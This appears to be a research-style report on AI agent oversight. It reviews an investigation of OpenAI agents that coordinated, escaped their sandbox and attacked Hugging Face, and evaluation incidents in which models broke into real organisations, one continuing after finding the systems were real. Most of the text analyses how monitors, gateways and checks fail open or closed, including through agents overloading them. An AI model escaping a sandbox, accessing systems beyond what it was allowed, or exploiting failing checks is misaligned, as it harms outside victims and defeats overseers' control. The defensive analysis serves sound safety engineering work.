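Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI defined the period they examined, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's response and the origin of the behaviour in training, so the investigators did not check OpenAI's claims about its production safeguards or examine why staff had let the June run continue.

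The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the research model. OpenAI provided about 1.2 million entries from the message board and the transcripts. It first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, then gave the investigators a much broader set after they pointed out the gap. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

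OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

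A more unusual weakness was that the three investigators, who had far too much text to read themselves, gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

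The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but admit that they might not have noticed if it had. Reading so many transcripts about cooperation between agents could have encouraged Sol to protect those agents. The main figures are more reliable than the anecdotes, because simple text searches and counts support many of the figures. A second analysis with another company's model would help check the rest, but OpenAI would have to share confidential transcripts more widely.

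The investigation also depended on OpenAI's invitation. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but The Next Web notes that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work.

### The changes OpenAI plans

OpenAI concludes that its controls must be independent of one another, so that an agent has to defeat all of them instead of one. It has made some of the following changes and is still working on others.

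| Change | Dependency it reduces | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Block direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, with a cache service where a task needs one | A package proxy as the barrier to the internet | The cache service |
| Run risky code in virtual machines, with separate network rules for the sandbox and the cluster | A single boundary around the agent | The settings of both layers |
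| Prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries | Credentials that could open a new route | The accounts that control those boundaries |
| Monitor reasoning in evaluations and training that use tools | General security tools as the only monitors | Reasoning that reflects what the agent does |
| Write down which behaviour requires escalation and who decides | One team's or one employee's judgement | People who follow the rules under pressure |
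| End an evaluation if nobody answers an alert | A person who is available | A monitor with few false alerts |
| Build a control that stops evaluations by type | Finding and stopping each run separately | A complete list of runs |
| Have OpenAI's own models attack the sandbox regularly | An earlier test that declared it safe | Models that find flaws and report them |

The first change could just move the problem. On May 26, agents in another training run used WebCache, the controlled web service, to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new cache service is a version of WebCache. Either way, a service that only returns stored copies would be safer than one that contacts live websites. OpenAI plans to allow live access only case by case, for some lower-risk work.

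The escalation rules most directly address what went wrong in May and June. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between agents as one of the signs that should trigger escalation. Such a rule would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it, and would have given the on-call staff in June less discretion to treat it as part of the test.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It wants to reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents they have no reason to trust. If this works, fewer agents will look for ways out of the sandbox. The effect will be difficult to measure, because agents that behave well in ordinary tests may behave differently after days on an impossible task.

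In the meantime, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

### One contractor and four AI companies

Other models reached real systems in 2026 without having to break out of their test environments, because some of those environments had internet access by mistake. They belonged to Irregular, an Israeli company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but it was involved in a separate OpenAI incident.

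| Company tested | What its model did | When the public learned of it | In Irregular's environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | July 21 | No |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | July 30 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website that shared its name with a fictional target | By August 7 | Yes |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at another organisation | By August 6 | Yes |
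| Google | Breached an outside system | By September 19 | Yes |

*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covered Meta's disclosure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was the last of the four labs to disclose the issue publicly, although Irregular had told all of them in late July.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarises the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same organisation. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

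According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude therefore believed every system it could reach was part of the exercise. Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed previously unknown flaws to leave their sandbox.

The models were also a poor backup for the missing barrier. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that in all four runs against the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually found evidence that the system was real and continued anyway. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was not. It published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems.

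The victims weren't a reliable backup either. Hugging Face had noticed its intruders, but Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

Irregular attributes all the incidents in its environment to one mistake. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The details offer some support, since OpenAI's incident and one of Anthropic's both began with a fictional company whose name belonged to a real website. The two may even have come from the same exercise.

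The claim still rests largely on Irregular's own account. The company would not tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem, and its August 14 report does not give the total number of incidents. The Blaze quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who accused Irregular of making several compromises sound like one. A single mistake can cause many break-ins, so Irregular could be right about the cause and still obscure the amount of harm.

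The available evidence suggests that the open internet connection was a common-cause failure at one supplier. The lack of detection was a separate problem that each client could have addressed. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring. On July 27, after its review, it told Irregular about the break-ins, and the other companies may have received their warnings only because of that review. If so, a client's safety depended partly on whether a competitor checked its own records.

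A simple test would probably have revealed the open connection. Before each evaluation, the client could run an ordinary script inside the environment that tries to contact a server it owns. If the server receives anything, the environment isn't isolated and the evaluation shouldn't start. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed this test, because it blocked direct connections and the agents got out through Artifactory.

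After a mistake, clients also need to find out which of their tests it affected. The commentary in SC Media recommends that each evaluation leave a record of the environment's version and settings, and that contracts let clients ask about past runs when the evaluator discovers a fault. Irregular has since described work on its setup documentation, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. Clients that kept their own copies of the settings and network logs would not have to rely on the contractor to report its mistakes.

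## What the system does when an oversight component stops

Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluation will end if nobody answers an alert. Engineers have to make a similar decision in advance for every check, because any check will be unavailable at some point. They can have it fail open, so the agent carries on without it, or fail closed, so the agent has to wait.

### A policy service that times out

Suppose the tool gateway gets its decisions from a policy service, a separate program that applies the company's rules to each command. The coding agent proposes to delete the orders table. The gateway sends the agent's name, the tool and the arguments to the policy service and waits up to two seconds for an answer. The policy service has run out of memory and doesn't respond. The gateway tries once more, in case the fault was brief, and again gets no answer.

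If the gateway fails open, it forwards the agent's command to delete the table without checking it. The database deletes the table, and the agent receives the usual success message. The log entry also looks normal unless the gateway records that it skipped the check. A gateway that fails closed returns an error instead, and the database keeps the table.

The agent's next step depends on the error it receives. The open-source project CNOE (2026) works with a gateway that returns the same error code when a rule forbids access and when the permission check times out. When an agent's tools fail to load, the system uses the error message to distinguish the two cases, and it retries after a timeout but never after a denial. Without this distinction, an agent might give up on legitimate work because of a brief fault, or keep retrying a command the company has forbidden.

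The tool gateway described in guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies policies to every call and refuses calls by default. This protects the orders table if nobody has written a rule about it, but the policy engine can apply the default only while it is running.

When a check fails, the system's response is often a side effect of how a programmer handled errors. *Fail-Closed*, by timetobuildbob, describes a permission check in the coding agent gptme that allowed a tool call whenever the check produced an error. The project had an automated test to confirm this behaviour, but the developers have since reversed both the behaviour and the test. AegisAgent, a small open-source gateway, takes a more deliberate approach. Its *Fail-closed behavior guide* lists what the gateway refuses when each of its parts fails. For example, the gateway does not start if its policy file contains an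 error.

Products also have different defaults. A security plugin described in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* blocks requests by default when a scan fails. Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* recommends failing open on developers' laptops, on build agents and in some production systems, and failing closed in strict production. A company that combines several products could therefore have some checks that fail open and others that fail closed without having chosen either.

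A failed check can also return a wrong answer instead of stopping. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had both kinds of failure on November 18, 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), a file for its bot detector grew beyond a limit of 200 entries, and the newer version of its software crashed and sent visitors error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned people away. A similar problem could occur if the gateway replaced a judge model's missing risk score with a default number. A low default would make the gateway fail open and a high one would make it fail closed. Either default would look like a real score in the log, so it is safer to record that the judge gave no answer.

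### A monitor that stops receiving records

A monitor beside the path cannot fail closed on its own, because the agents don't wait for it. Suppose the program that copies records to the monitor crashes at two in the morning. The agents keep working, and the monitor keeps running, but it has nothing to read and raises no alerts. At nine, the engineer on duty sees that there were no alerts overnight and has no reason to look further. The monitor has failed open, and it always will unless something checks that it is working and can stop the agents if it isn't.

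*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that a single Cloudflare product, Access, failed in both ways during the outage. Access controls who can log in to a company's private applications. When it lost the data store that held its policies and users' identities, it refused every login that depended on identity. But it also failed to save the logs for remote sessions that were already open with command logging switched on, so overseers lost the record of what those users did.

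Operators can detect a stopped monitor with a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show it is running. If the monitor sends one every 30 seconds, another program can raise an alarm after three missed messages. In the overnight example, however, the heartbeats would have continued because the monitor was still working. The message should therefore include the time and number of the last record the monitor processed, so the other program can compare them with the gateway's count.

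The program that receives the heartbeats should run on different infrastructure from the component that sends them. Google Cloud had a large outage on June 12, 2025. Some customers' monitoring failed because it also ran on Google Cloud, according to Google's report, which the software company Ventrata reproduces.

A planted test case, such as the deletion of a dummy table, checks more of the chain. Running one every five minutes would reveal a crashed copying program, a full queue or a monitor that had stopped producing scores. Cloudflare's first automated test detected the November outage three minutes after customers began to see errors, but engineers then took almost three hours to find and fix the cause.

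The tool gateway can turn missed tests into a stop by requiring a permit that expires. Suppose each test case the monitor flags renews the agents' permit for 15 minutes. If the monitor stops working, it misses three tests in a row, the permit expires, and the gateway suspends the agents. At one million actions a day, the agents can take at most about 10,400 actions in that time, compared with 333,000 in an eight-hour night. If the company stores the records, the monitor can read those 10,400 once it recovers. The permit service doesn't need its own monitor, because permits also expire if the service crashes.

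The planted cases should be easy for the monitor to detect. A working monitor that flags 90% of them would miss three in a row about once every four days and cause a needless suspension each time. At 99%, this would happen about once in ten years. Easy cases show only that the monitor is working, so the company still needs harder ones to measure what it catches.

### What 99.9% availability means

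Suppose a check is available 99.9% of the time and the agents take one million actions a day, spread evenly. In a year, the check is down for:

365 × 24 × 0.001 = 8.76 hours

The number of actions in that time is:

365 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 365,000

If the check fails open, about 365,000 actions a year go through unchecked. If it fails closed, it blocks the same number.

Pingoru's *PortKey Outage History* lists 12 outages totalling 35 hours over two years for Portkey, a commercial model gateway. That averages 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as in the example, although the service was slow rather than completely stopped for some of that time.

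The more checks a system has, the more often failing closed will block its actions. If an action needs answers from five checks, each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, at least one will be down for a total of about 44 hours a year. A company that keeps adding checks will therefore come under pressure to let some of them fail open.

To compare the two policies, suppose again that 0.01% of actions are harmful and that the check normally catches 90% of those. Of the 365,000 actions during outages, about 37 are harmful, and the check would have caught 33 of them. Failing closed blocks about 11,000 actions for each harmful one that the check would have caught. If each blocked action costs one cent in delay, the company pays about $110 to prevent one harmful action. $110 is a low price for preventing the deletion of an orders table, but a high one for preventing a badly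 named file.

This comparison treats outages as random, but an agent can cause one by sending a lot of traffic, as OpenAI's agents did when they crashed Artifactory. If the policy service fails open under heavy load, an agent that floods it with requests removes the check on its own actions, whether or not it means to. An outside attacker could do this on purpose. For irreversible actions, this is a strong reason to fail closed, even when failing open seems better on average.

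### When each is worse

Cloudflare has chosen different policies for different checks. It built Access to fail closed, because failing open could let strangers into private applications. For the bot detector, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the software should have let traffic through with a passable score, since a few hours of less accurate bot detection would have done much less harm than taking websites offline. Google reached a similar conclusion about the cloud policy and quota check that failed in June 2025, and plans to make it fail open. The bot detector and quota check offer little guidance for overseeing an agent that can delete a customer's data, because a single unchecked action may do lasting damage.

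Failing closed can be dangerous when an agent is halfway through a task. Suppose the coding agent takes the company's shop offline, upgrades the database and is about to bring the shop back when the policy service stops. A gateway that refuses every command keeps the shop closed for the whole outage. Engineers can avoid this by having the policy service approve the whole task before it starts, along with the commands needed to return the shop to a safe state. The gateway stores that approval and can let the agent finish or undo the work during an outage. Some database changes can also run as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but a transaction can't undo changes to a website or an email that has already been sent.

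A sudden stop may also take a long time to repair. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, a data centre in its UK region lost power at 07:00. Power returned to the machine halls at 08:20, but services were not fully available to customers until 12:11. Many storage devices had shut down abruptly and had to recover before engineers could safely restore the services that used them.

Failing closed can also lock out the people who have to fix the problem. During both of Cloudflare's big outages in late 2025, its own security systems kept staff from tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot test that was down. Earlier that year, in June, an emergency control for disconnecting Cloudflare's device software failed because it relied on the same data store as the software.

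The coding agent's stop control therefore shouldn't need permission from the policy service. Engineers also need an emergency login that works while the usual one is down. Since this login bypasses a check, the company should limit it to a few people and record its use on a system that doesn't depend on the failed component.

### Modes between open and closed

During an outage, a gateway can treat actions differently according to how much harm they could do. The simplest option is to let agents read but not change anything. AegisAgent does something similar by refusing changes and other high-risk actions when its gateway is unreachable. The coding agent could still examine the database and plan its work. But reading can also do harm, for example if the agent copies customers' data into a web search. A read-only database account would prevent changes to the database but not such a leak.

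Risky actions can also wait in a queue until the policy service returns. If 5% of actions are risky, a three-hour outage leaves about 6,250 of them waiting, and releasing them all at once could bring the service down again. After Cloudflare fixed the cause of its November outage, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its dashboard for about 50 minutes. Queued actions can become outdated while they wait. A table that held only test data when the agent proposed to delete it may contain real orders three hours later, so the gateway should check the current state or ask the agent to propose the action again.

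Third, the gateway can store a short set of rules itself, such as allowing changes to test databases and refusing all deletions in production. It might instead use its last copy of the full rules, but a permission the company has just withdrawn would remain valid, so the copy should expire. Engineers need to prepare this fallback mode in advance. In June 2025, 77 minutes after the outage started, Cloudflare's engineers began relaxing rules that depended on users' identities.

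Human approval is practical only for a small share of actions. At five minutes each, reviewing all the risky ones would require about 174 reviewers on duty at all times, so a company with four on duty would have to refuse or queue most of them.

Operators should know exactly which protection an intermediate mode removes. During the June outage, Cloudflare switched off one call in its bot test so that visitors could get through. The test could still detect bots, but it accepted valid tokens more than once, which an attacker might have exploited. Cloudflare could therefore tell its customers which weakness had existed and for how long.

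Engineers also need to test the switch that starts such a mode. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's staff used a kill switch to quickly disable some internal test rules. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch many times before, but never on this type of rule. A bug several years old then made the older version of Cloudflare's software return errors (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

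### Failover to another model or provider

Failover means switching automatically to a backup when the main component fails. In a model gateway, an error or a timeout usually triggers it. The gateway then sends the same request to a second provider and returns that provider's reply to the agent. An example configuration in the Envoy AI Gateway documentation tries each level of backup once and moves on to the next after a failed connection or a general server error.

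This keeps the service running, but the backup route may lack some of the oversight that the company has on the main one.

| Safeguard | Why the backup route may lack it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The first provider supplied them, or engineers attached them to one model | Run its own filters in the gateway for every model |
| Logs | The second provider keeps different records or deletes them sooner | Log both routes at the gateway |
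| Monitor | Engineers set its threshold using the first model's output | Test it on the backup model in advance |
| Data rules | The second provider processes data in another country | Limit which requests may use the backup |

Salesforce's failover for its business agents covers models from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. If both services offer the same model, the monitor's test results are more likely to remain valid after the switch, though the services may filter and store requests differently. The gateway should record which route produced each reply. Cloudflare's AI gateway provides this information in its response header.

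An outage on February 27, 2026 shows how failover can undo a provider's decision to fail closed. All of Google's Gemini models on its Vertex AI service depended on one safety filtering service. According to Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), a configuration change disrupted the filter and caused errors on every Gemini model for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The failed requests did not reach a model unfiltered. If a customer's gateway had responded to the errors by switching to another provider, the agents would have kept working, but without Google's filter. The combined system would then have failed open if the second provider had no equivalent filter.

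The gateway could not have detected this from the errors, which indicated only an overload or an unavailable service. Pay-as-you-go customers mostly got the error code for exhausted resources, which they might have put down to their own heavy use. Switching to a different Gemini model would not have helped, because all the models shared the filter. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), the outage also affected the AI agent in Google's customer support.

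Failover inside a gateway does not help when the gateway itself stops. IsDown's *AI Gateway is unavailable* (2025) records that the gateway run by the software company Vercel was down for about an hour on November 4, 2025. An application with a key for its model provider could have called the provider directly, but those calls would have bypassed any filters and logs in the gateway. A company that wants to keep working through such an outage without losing those controls needs a second gateway with the same rules on different infrastructure.

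### Backups that shared the failed part

It can be hard to find infrastructure that is really different. CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* traces Cloudflare's June 2025 outage to a Google Cloud outage the same day. Google ran a copy of its policy and quota check in each region, so a fault in one region should have left the others working. It had also introduced new code one region at a time, but the code contained a bug that only a certain kind of policy change could trigger, so the rollout never exposed it. A policy with blank fields then reached every region within seconds and the check crashed in all of them, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025).

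Every location running Cloudflare's data store depended on a central store, part of which ran on the outside provider's cloud. The data store had also appeared to have no single point of failure, because it ran independently in each location. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company had moved to a single outside provider earlier that year because using several had led to inconsistent data and extra work. The company knew that the move increased the risk, but intended it to be temporary while it built its own storage.

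The outage spread to model gateways. At its worst, 97% of requests to Cloudflare's AI gateway failed. Pingoru's *PortKey incident* (2025) shows that Portkey's dashboard failed and its gateway slowed during the same outage. A company that used one of these gateways as a backup for the other would have had two impaired gateways. According to a second Pingoru record, *PortKey incident* (2025), Portkey's gateway failed intermittently for two and a half hours on November 18, this time because of the outage at Cloudflare.

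During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved two services to the older version of its software as a bypass. That version read the same faulty file, so it was not an independent backup. The move still helped, because the older version returned wrong scores instead of crashing like the newer one. In December, the kill switch bug crashed only the older version. An operator who repeated the November bypass would have made the December outage worse.

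Google's power failure in October 2026 involved a more basic shared fault, because the active and standby controllers for the backup generators ran the same program and read the same sensors. The data centre had two main electricity feeds, but staff had disconnected one for repairs. When the other failed, the generators should have started before the batteries ran out, which would take roughly five minutes. But the sensors still detected voltage on the disconnected feed, because they measured it before the point where staff had disconnected it, so neither controller started the generators. The same reading caused the controller to block staff when they tried to switch the power remotely, so the shared sensors had disabled both the automatic backup and the first manual one. Staff eventually restored power by moving the site to a standby supply.

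The failure then affected the region's other zones, which are groups of machines that customers use as backups for each other. So much work moved out of the failed zone that the others ran short of capacity, and some customers' failovers did not succeed. For one database service, automatic failover began up to 95 minutes late because the signal to start it was delayed.

If an AI company's policy service and monitor fail over at the same time as thousands of agents, they have to compete with the agents for the remaining machines, and the agents may be running again first. The company can reserve capacity for the oversight components and keep the agents suspended until the monitor has flagged a planted test case in the new zone.

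## Finding single points of failure with fault trees and hazard analysis

Cloudflare knew before its June 2025 outage that its data store depended on a single outside provider. Many other shared parts go unnoticed until they fail. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have developed methods for finding them earlier, and three of them suit the coding agent. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted outcome. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands that keep a system safe and the information they are based on.

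To compare the methods, suppose the tool gateway and the monitor read the same configuration file, which lists the kinds of action they must check. If somebody leaves deletions off the list, neither checks a command to delete the orders table.

### Going through the parts

In an FMEA, engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes this bottom-up method among ways to manage the risks of language-model systems without estimating probabilities. Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of noticing, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. With invented scores, part of the analysis for the coding agent might look like this:

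| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a harmful deletion | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |
| The tool gateway misses a harmful deletion | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |
| Nobody reads an alert | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| The shared configuration file omits deletions | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| The model gateway stops | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

An FMEA is good at covering dull parts that people would overlook when imagining a dramatic accident. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the list to organisational causes, such as unclear escalation paths and weak change control, and to changes in the interfaces of outside tools. In the example, a new version of the database client might rename the deletion command, so the gateway's rule would no longer match it.

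The ranking is less helpful. The configuration error comes fourth because it is rare, although it is the only failure in the table that by itself lets a deletion through unnoticed. The monitor comes first, although the gateway would usually block a deletion that the monitor missed. Engineers normally consider one failure at a time and assume that everything else works, so they may never consider the gateway and the monitor missing the same deletion. This gap is serious for AI agents because *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a large study of faults in agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component and often start where a model's output meets ordinary program code.

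Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity levels from FMEA to decide which of their monitors' findings a person should read. They tested this on an early version of an agent system that checks company accounts for unrecorded debts. They ran the system 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. The sorting rules sent 243 of the 10,453 findings (about 2%) to people and left the rest to automated tracking.

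This would save reviewers a lot of work, but the monitors' results looked the same for documents with planted errors as for clean ones, so the test gives no evidence that the 243 findings included the errors that mattered. Boston and colleagues blame faulty connections between the stages of the system. A separate monitor detected one of these in every run. They may be right, but all 220 runs used the defective system, so nobody knows whether the monitors would have found the errors if it had been repaired. If the explanation is correct, a structural fault can stop several monitors from detecting errors at once, and engineers should look for such faults before they fine-tune any monitor.

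### Working backwards from an outcome

Fault trees represent combinations of failures directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a possible catastrophe into smaller events and combined their probabilities.

Engineers begin with one outcome, here that the agent deletes the orders table and nobody notices. They work out what could bring this about directly, and whether any one cause is enough (an OR) or several must occur together (an AND). They then do the same for each cause until they reach events that they don't need to break down further. For the coding agent, with invented probabilities for each harmful deletion, the tree looks like this:

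- The deletion runs unnoticed if EITHER:
  - a shared configuration error disables both checks (0.01), OR
  - BOTH of these happen:
    - the gateway misses the deletion (0.1), AND
    - the monitoring chain fails, because EITHER:
      - the monitor misses the deletion (0.1), OR
      - the alert goes unread (0.05).

A cut set is any combination of events that produces the outcome. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. A gateway miss, a monitor miss and an unread alert together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the two misses are enough. This tree has three minimal cut sets:

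- the shared configuration error alone
- a gateway miss and a monitor miss
- a gateway miss and an unread alert

The configuration error is a single point of failure because it is the only member of its set. The gateway appears in two sets but is not a single point of failure, because the monitor and the alert can still work when the gateway misses something.

If the events are independent, the probability of each set is the product of the probabilities in it. Adding up the three sets gives:

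0.01 + (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.025

About one harmful deletion in 40 would go unnoticed. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a deletion more than once when more than one set occurs. The exact figure is about 0.024. Assuming independence could cause a larger error, as in the earlier calculation of the joint miss rate.

An engineer who overlooked the shared file would have calculated 0.015 and might have spent the whole budget on a better monitor. The engineer can use the tree to compare that plan with giving each check its own configuration file. Suppose each file has the same 0.01 chance of an error. Either check can then fail through an ordinary miss or an error in its own file, with a combined chance of about 0.11.

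| Design | Calculation | Chance that a deletion goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.05) | 0.025 |
| Monitor's miss rate halved | 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.05) | 0.020 |
| Separate configuration files | 0.11 × (0.11 + 0.05) | 0.018 |

Using separate files helps more than halving the monitor's miss rate. Two files could now contain an error, but an error in one no longer disables both checks. If the checks shared a file, the total would still be 0.015 with a monitor that missed nothing and 0.01 with a perfect gateway.

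The average also doesn't show when misses happen. Ordinary misses are scattered over the year, but if the shared file is wrong 1% of the time, every harmful deletion made during that time goes unnoticed, and that time adds up to more than three and a half days a year. An agent that repeats a mistake during those days will get it past both checks every time.

Cut sets can also help after an accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses fault trees to work out why something has gone wrong, and shows how minimal cut sets give rise to actual causes. Suppose investigators find that the gateway missed the deletion, the monitor flagged it and nobody read the alert. The only cut set whose events all occurred is then the gateway miss together with the unread alert. Fixing either would have prevented the outcome, but improving the monitor would have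 made no difference.

A fault tree covers only the outcome at its top. The tree above leaves out the case of an agent copying customers' orders to a public website, which an FMEA of the sandbox exit might have revealed. The tree also doesn't lead engineers to cases where every part works as intended and the company still loses the table.

### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

STPA is designed for such cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four steps. First, analysts define the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands in one direction and feedback in the other. Third, they work out how each command could become unsafe. Fourth, they look for reasons why that might happen.

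In the running example, the loss is the customers' orders and one of the commands is the engineer's order to stop the agent. That command could be unsafe in four ways:

- The engineer doesn't give it while the agent is deleting orders.
- The engineer gives it when stopping does harm, such as halfway through a database upgrade.
- The engineer gives it too late, after the table has gone.
- The stop doesn't last long enough, and the agent resumes before anyone has fixed the fault.

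Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found the late stop when they analysed a coding agent inside an AI company. The stop may be late because the signal is waiting in a queue or has got lost on its way to the person who needs it, or because that person knows about the problem but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the running example, the engineer might need approval from a manager who is on a plane. An FMEA could easily miss this, because the monitor, the phone, the engineer and the stop control all work.

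The diagram also shows where feedback is missing. Mylius gives the example of a program that resets an agent's memory so that the agent can't carry information from one task to the next. A bug leaves some of the memory in place, and because nothing checks the result, everyone relies on a reset that didn't work. The Windows user who was told that a deletion had stopped had a similar problem. Engineers can find such gaps in the diagram by checking that each important command has a feedback arrow, one that comes from the process itself rather than from the software that sent the command.

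Mylius analysed an existing sketch of a safety argument for an agent that does research with an AI company's secret code, listing 18 hazards and working through one in which the agent sends code to outsiders. Mylius found that staff might detect a theft but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish the research, or because security staff lacked the authority to overrule research managers. The agent might also persuade a human auditor to approve harmful work.

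These routes to an accident are plausible, but nobody has observed them. The original sketch did not aim to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it doesn't prove that STPA is better than other methods. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The paper's best evidence that STPA is useful in practice comes from a Google trial on ordinary service reliability. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement with hindsight, but the trial took little staff time for a large company.

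Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a generic AI company. Besides STPA, they used a related method to look for missing roles in published safety frameworks. The documents named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. They named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may well have assigned these roles internally, as the researchers point out, but outsiders can't check.

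STPA can also produce rules for a tool gateway. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and mentions the appointment in an email to a colleague. Both the calendar tool and the email tool work, and the harm comes from using one after the other.

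From this, Doshi and colleagues derived a rule that private details must not reach people who are not attending the event, to be enforced by software outside the agent. They then wrote a small mathematical model of the system and had a program search its possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The result applies only to the model, because they had not yet built the software. It also depends on labels that mark data as private. If private data were mislabeled, no rule relying on that label would stop a leak, so the labels could become a single point of failure.

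An STPA of a large system involves a lot of repetitive work. Ten controllers with five commands each, and four ways for each command to be unsafe, make 200 cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates a slot for every case and a language model fills it in. The software can guarantee that every listed case has a slot, but it can't guarantee a sensible answer or add a controller that nobody listed. Carlucci and colleagues, who also used language models to suggest scenarios, warn that the suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

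Unlike a fault tree, STPA doesn't show which failures have to coincide or how likely they are. Engineers can use FMEA and STPA to find events, and then use fault trees to see how those events combine. For example, they could draw a second tree for a deletion that someone notices but fails to prevent, and include the late stop and the false confirmation in it.

### Dependencies that a diagram of boxes hides

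A typical system diagram shows the gateway and the monitor as separate boxes, with arrows for the data between them. It usually doesn't show what both components depend on. To find these shared dependencies, engineers can list every login, machine, administrator, model and document that each component relies on, then add the loss of each one to the fault tree wherever it has an effect.

Suppose the gateway and the monitor both use an identity service, which confirms which program is calling. Let I stand for a failure of that service, G for a gateway miss, M for a monitor miss and A for an unread alert. In the logic of fault trees, a plus sign means OR and a multiplication sign means AND:

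(G + I) × (M + A + I) = I + G × (M + A)

On the left, the identity service appears once in each branch as one of several possible causes. On the right, it appears by itself because its failure alone would defeat both branches.

This holds only if the gateway fails open when the identity service is down, so the fault tree has to include what each component does when something it depends on is unavailable.

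The running example could contain at least five dependencies of this kind.

| Shared dependency | How the checks might share it | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | The gateway and the monitor both use it to log in to other services | The service stops and the gateway fails open |
| Cloud region | The gateway's policy service and the monitor run there, while the agent runs elsewhere | The region loses power and the gateway fails open |
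| Administrator account | One account can change the settings of both checks | A thief or a careless administrator switches them off |
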